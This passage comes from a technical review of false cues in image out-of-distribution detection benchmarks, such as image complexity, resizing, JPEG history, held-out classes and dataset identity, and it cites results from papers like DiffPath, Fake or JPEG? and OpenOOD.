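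Matching images by file size would be a serious problem on CIFAR-10 to SVHN. The file-size AUROC suggests that the datasets' average file sizes are about two standard deviations apart. If the sizes are normally distributed with equal spreads, matching would keep only about 31% of each dataset. The average matched CIFAR-10 image would be one standard deviation simpler than the dataset's average, and the average matched SVHN image would be one standard deviation more complex.

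The matched images might mostly show objects on plain backgrounds and house numbers on noisy or cluttered walls. A detector could do better or worse on them than on typical images. Publishing a random sample of the matched images, along with the share from each class, would help readers judge this. Confidence intervals would also be about 1.8 times as wide, because the comparison would use fewer than a third of the images.

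Some pairs of datasets overlap too little in complexity to be matched. In Serrà and colleagues' results, file size separates CIFAR-10 from MNIST almost perfectly, so the two can't be compared at equal size. Adding noise to the simpler dataset could equalize the sizes without discarding any images, but a detector could then succeed by recognizing the noise.

Images with equal PNG sizes may still differ in other measures of complexity, such as contrast or total variation. Repeating the comparison with a second measure would show whether the result depends on the compressor.

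### False cues from resizing

DiffPath shows how much image preparation can affect a result. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) describes the method, which is designed to use one pretrained diffusion model for every ID dataset. It moves an image step by step toward pure noise and measures how quickly the path changes and how sharply it curves. It then estimates how common those measurements are among ID training images and flags images with rare values.

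With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, a model trained on ImageNet reached an AUROC of 0.856 using the rate of change alone and 0.965 using the curvature alone. Likelihood under a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 0.091, which means it usually ranked SVHN images as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. Shoushtari and colleagues list 0.545 for diffusion likelihood, which is close to chance.

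On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, DiffPath's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when the researchers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. DiffPath doesn't train its network on the ID dataset and learns only the usual values of a few measurements. The blur from enlarging images could easily shift those values. Without that blur, the measurements no longer separated CelebA's faces from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

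Bomatter and colleagues therefore shrink the higher-resolution dataset in their own tests. This avoids the most obvious blur, but shrinking can leave jagged artifacts. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* uses Lanczos interpolation to reduce them. Using the same method for every dataset still doesn't give the images the same processing history because, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, the makers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN had already shrunk their images in arbitrary ways.

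Testers can use ID images to measure how much a detector responds to traces of image processing. For 32 by 32 images, they could enlarge half of the test set, shrink it back to the original size, and label that half OOD. The content hasn't changed, so a detector that responds only to content should have an AUROC near 0.5. If the AUROC is much higher, resizing alone raises the detector's OOD scores, and a good result on a resized OOD dataset may have the same cause.

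### False cues from past JPEG compression

An image's earlier compression can also reveal which dataset it came from. Much of the evidence comes from detectors of AI-generated images. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied GenImage, a benchmark that combines ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, mostly at quality 96, while the generated images are PNGs.

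Compressing the generated images made trained classifiers more likely to label them as natural. Compression might have destroyed traces of the generators, so Grommelt and colleagues also tested uncompressed photographs of faces. A classifier trained to detect images generated by Midjourney correctly labeled 80.5% of the photographs as natural. Its accuracy rose to 94.8% when they saved the same photographs as JPEGs at quality 95, and to 100% at quality 60. These photographs had no generator traces to destroy, so the classifier must have treated compression as a sign that an image was natural.

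Image dimensions were another cue. The generator BigGAN produces 128 by 128 images, and a classifier trained on them made most of its mistakes on natural photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. Grommelt and colleagues found this by also stratifying the results, computing accuracy separately for each range of dimensions. Removing both cues from the training data raised accuracy across generators by more than 11 percentage points for two architectures.

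Detectors that don't train on the benchmark may depend less on JPEG history. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, re-encoded all the images in a GenImage sample as JPEGs at quality 95. The overall AUROCs of four training-free detection scores changed by about 0.01 or less.

The re-encoding had more effect on how robust the scores appeared. Before re-encoding, one reconstruction score seemed to improve under heavy compression, from 0.740 to 0.762. After re-encoding, it rose only from 0.749 to 0.760, and almost all of that rise came from BigGAN images.

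Resizing mattered much more. When Zhou and Wang resized all images to 512 pixels, another reconstruction score's AUROC on BigGAN images was 0.911, compared with 0.528 at the original resolution. On Midjourney images, resizing had the opposite effect, with an AUROC of 0.834 after resizing and 0.989 at the original resolution. Each figure uses only 100 generated images, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

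An OOD benchmark can have the same problem if its ID images were once JPEGs and its OOD images were not. The file extension doesn't reliably show whether an image was once a JPEG, because one of the datasets that Grommelt and colleagues surveyed stores former JPEGs as PNG files. Re-encoding every image with the same settings makes the last encoding step identical but can't undo the earlier ones.

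### Held-out classes

Taking the ID and OOD images from one dataset avoids most differences in how the images were prepared. Ahmed and Courville recommend training on nine of CIFAR-10's classes, treating the tenth as OOD, and repeating this for every class. As in one-class experiments, a detector with a fixed preference for simple or complex images averages an AUROC of 0.5 across the ten tests. Building the tests requires class labels, but the detector can be trained without them.

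These tests are hard even for detectors that use labels. When Ahmed and Courville used a classifier's confidence as the score, average precision was 34.9% overall, compared with 10% for guessing. It ranged from 14.1% for automobiles to 49.1% for deer. Automobiles may be hard to detect because the classifier still trains on trucks.

Ahmed and Courville discourage one-class experiments like those of Doorenbos and colleagues, because real one-class problems usually involve subtle variations of the same object.

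Neither arrangement removes complexity completely. A single class can be simpler than the rest, and a two-sided rule doesn't necessarily average 0.5. Backgrounds can also reveal the class. In ImageNet, ringneck snakes are often photographed in someone's hand, and race cars usually appear on race tracks. Rotating through all the classes makes the average less dependent on any one of these cues, and researchers can also use size bands within each test.

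### Curated benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues divide the OOD datasets in OpenOOD v1.5 into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far group is MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. They removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with CIFAR's. Removing them makes the labels more accurate but doesn't make the groups equally complex.

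The far datasets are described as different from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level statistics, but their complexity varies widely when measured by Lin and colleagues' PNG sizes. MNIST has a bit ratio of 0.20 and SVHN 0.76, while Textures has 0.95 and Places365 has 0.99, the same as CIFAR-100 in the near group. An average over the far group therefore mixes datasets that differ greatly from CIFAR-10 in complexity with datasets that barely differ, so the results for individual datasets are more informative.

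For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. This grouping can show which datasets are hard but not why. If detectors struggle with complex images, for example, a complex dataset could end up in the near group even if its content is very different from ImageNet's.

The full-spectrum version is a more direct test for people who care only about content. Its ID test set adds images in other styles and 10,000 corrupted photographs, spread evenly over 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The ID images therefore vary more in complexity, so a detector that flags unusual file sizes should produce more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found this version significantly challenging for all current approaches.

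NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD datasets for ImageNet, contains 5,879 images from 64 classes, chosen by hand to keep ImageNet objects out of the OOD set. In less carefully checked datasets, a picture of the sky may contain an airplane, which is an ImageNet class. Removing such images prevents a detector from being penalized for correctly treating them as in-distribution, but it doesn't control for file size.

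ICONIC-444 controls how the images are taken. Krumpl and colleagues photographed small objects, mostly foods such as grains and nuts, as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. The dataset has more than 3.1 million images in 444 classes, all taken with the same type of camera and lighting against the same blue background. When the ID and OOD images both come from ICONIC-444, this removes many of the differences found between ordinary benchmark datasets. The "extreme" OOD sets bring those differences back because they come from outside collections such as ImageNet and Places365.

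Image size could still be a cue in ICONIC-444. The crops range from 256 by 256 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, depending on the largest object expected in each class. If a tester resizes all the crops to the same size, some classes lose more detail than others, much as in the DiffPath example. The amount of plain blue background can also vary, which affects file size.

The 53 classes with deliberate defects may offer the best control. For example, Krumpl and colleagues drilled holes in pasta, broke it and marked it with small colored dots. Testing intact against damaged pasta would keep the material and setup the same, although holes and dots could still change file size slightly. Their baseline results cover 22 methods for classifiers trained with labels, so they don't show how unsupervised detectors would perform.

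### When a detector learns the dataset's identity

Fitting a detector to OOD examples can also introduce a false cue, because the detector may learn to recognize the dataset they came from. Testing it on other images from that dataset shows whether it has memorized individual images, but not whether it has learned to recognize the dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect by fitting detectors to some OOD datasets and testing them on another.

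The table gives the average AUROCs. "Same dataset" means that the fit used different images from the OOD dataset on which it was tested.

| What the detector fits to OOD data | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Linear weights on 13 summary measurements | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
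| Linear weights on all the classifier's features | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear fit to all the features does worse on an unseen OOD dataset than a score with no fitting, although it looks excellent by the usual method. On ImageNet, it keeps a small part of its gain.

Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. Let Δ be the shift from the average features of ID images to those of an OOD dataset, with its length measured in standard deviations of the ID features. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. For a linear detector, the separation lost by fitting to the other datasets is

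‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

For example, if Δ has length 3 and cos θ is 0.5, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5, and with normally distributed scores the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86. Across 274 combinations of classifiers and inputs on ImageNet, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured loss.

Lee and Kang studied classifiers trained on labels and did not measure complexity, but their controls point to another cause for the drop in AUROC on unseen datasets. They compared two detectors that used the same distances from an image to each class, but sorted the distances for one of them to hide which class each distance belonged to. In a 13-dimensional version on CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell by 0.178 on unseen datasets with unsorted distances and by 0.057 with sorted ones. Much of the loss therefore came from learning which ID classes a particular OOD dataset resembled.

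If researchers choose a complexity correction because it works on SVHN, testing it on more SVHN images won't show whether it works on datasets more complex than the training data.

Lee and Kang found that one kind of fitting, tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset, did not inflate results on either benchmark. That finding may not apply to complexity, where a single choice, such as the direction of the file-size rule, can turn failure into success. A stricter test would be to choose a correction's settings using only OOD datasets simpler than the ID data, evaluate it on more complex ones, and then repeat with the two groups swapped.
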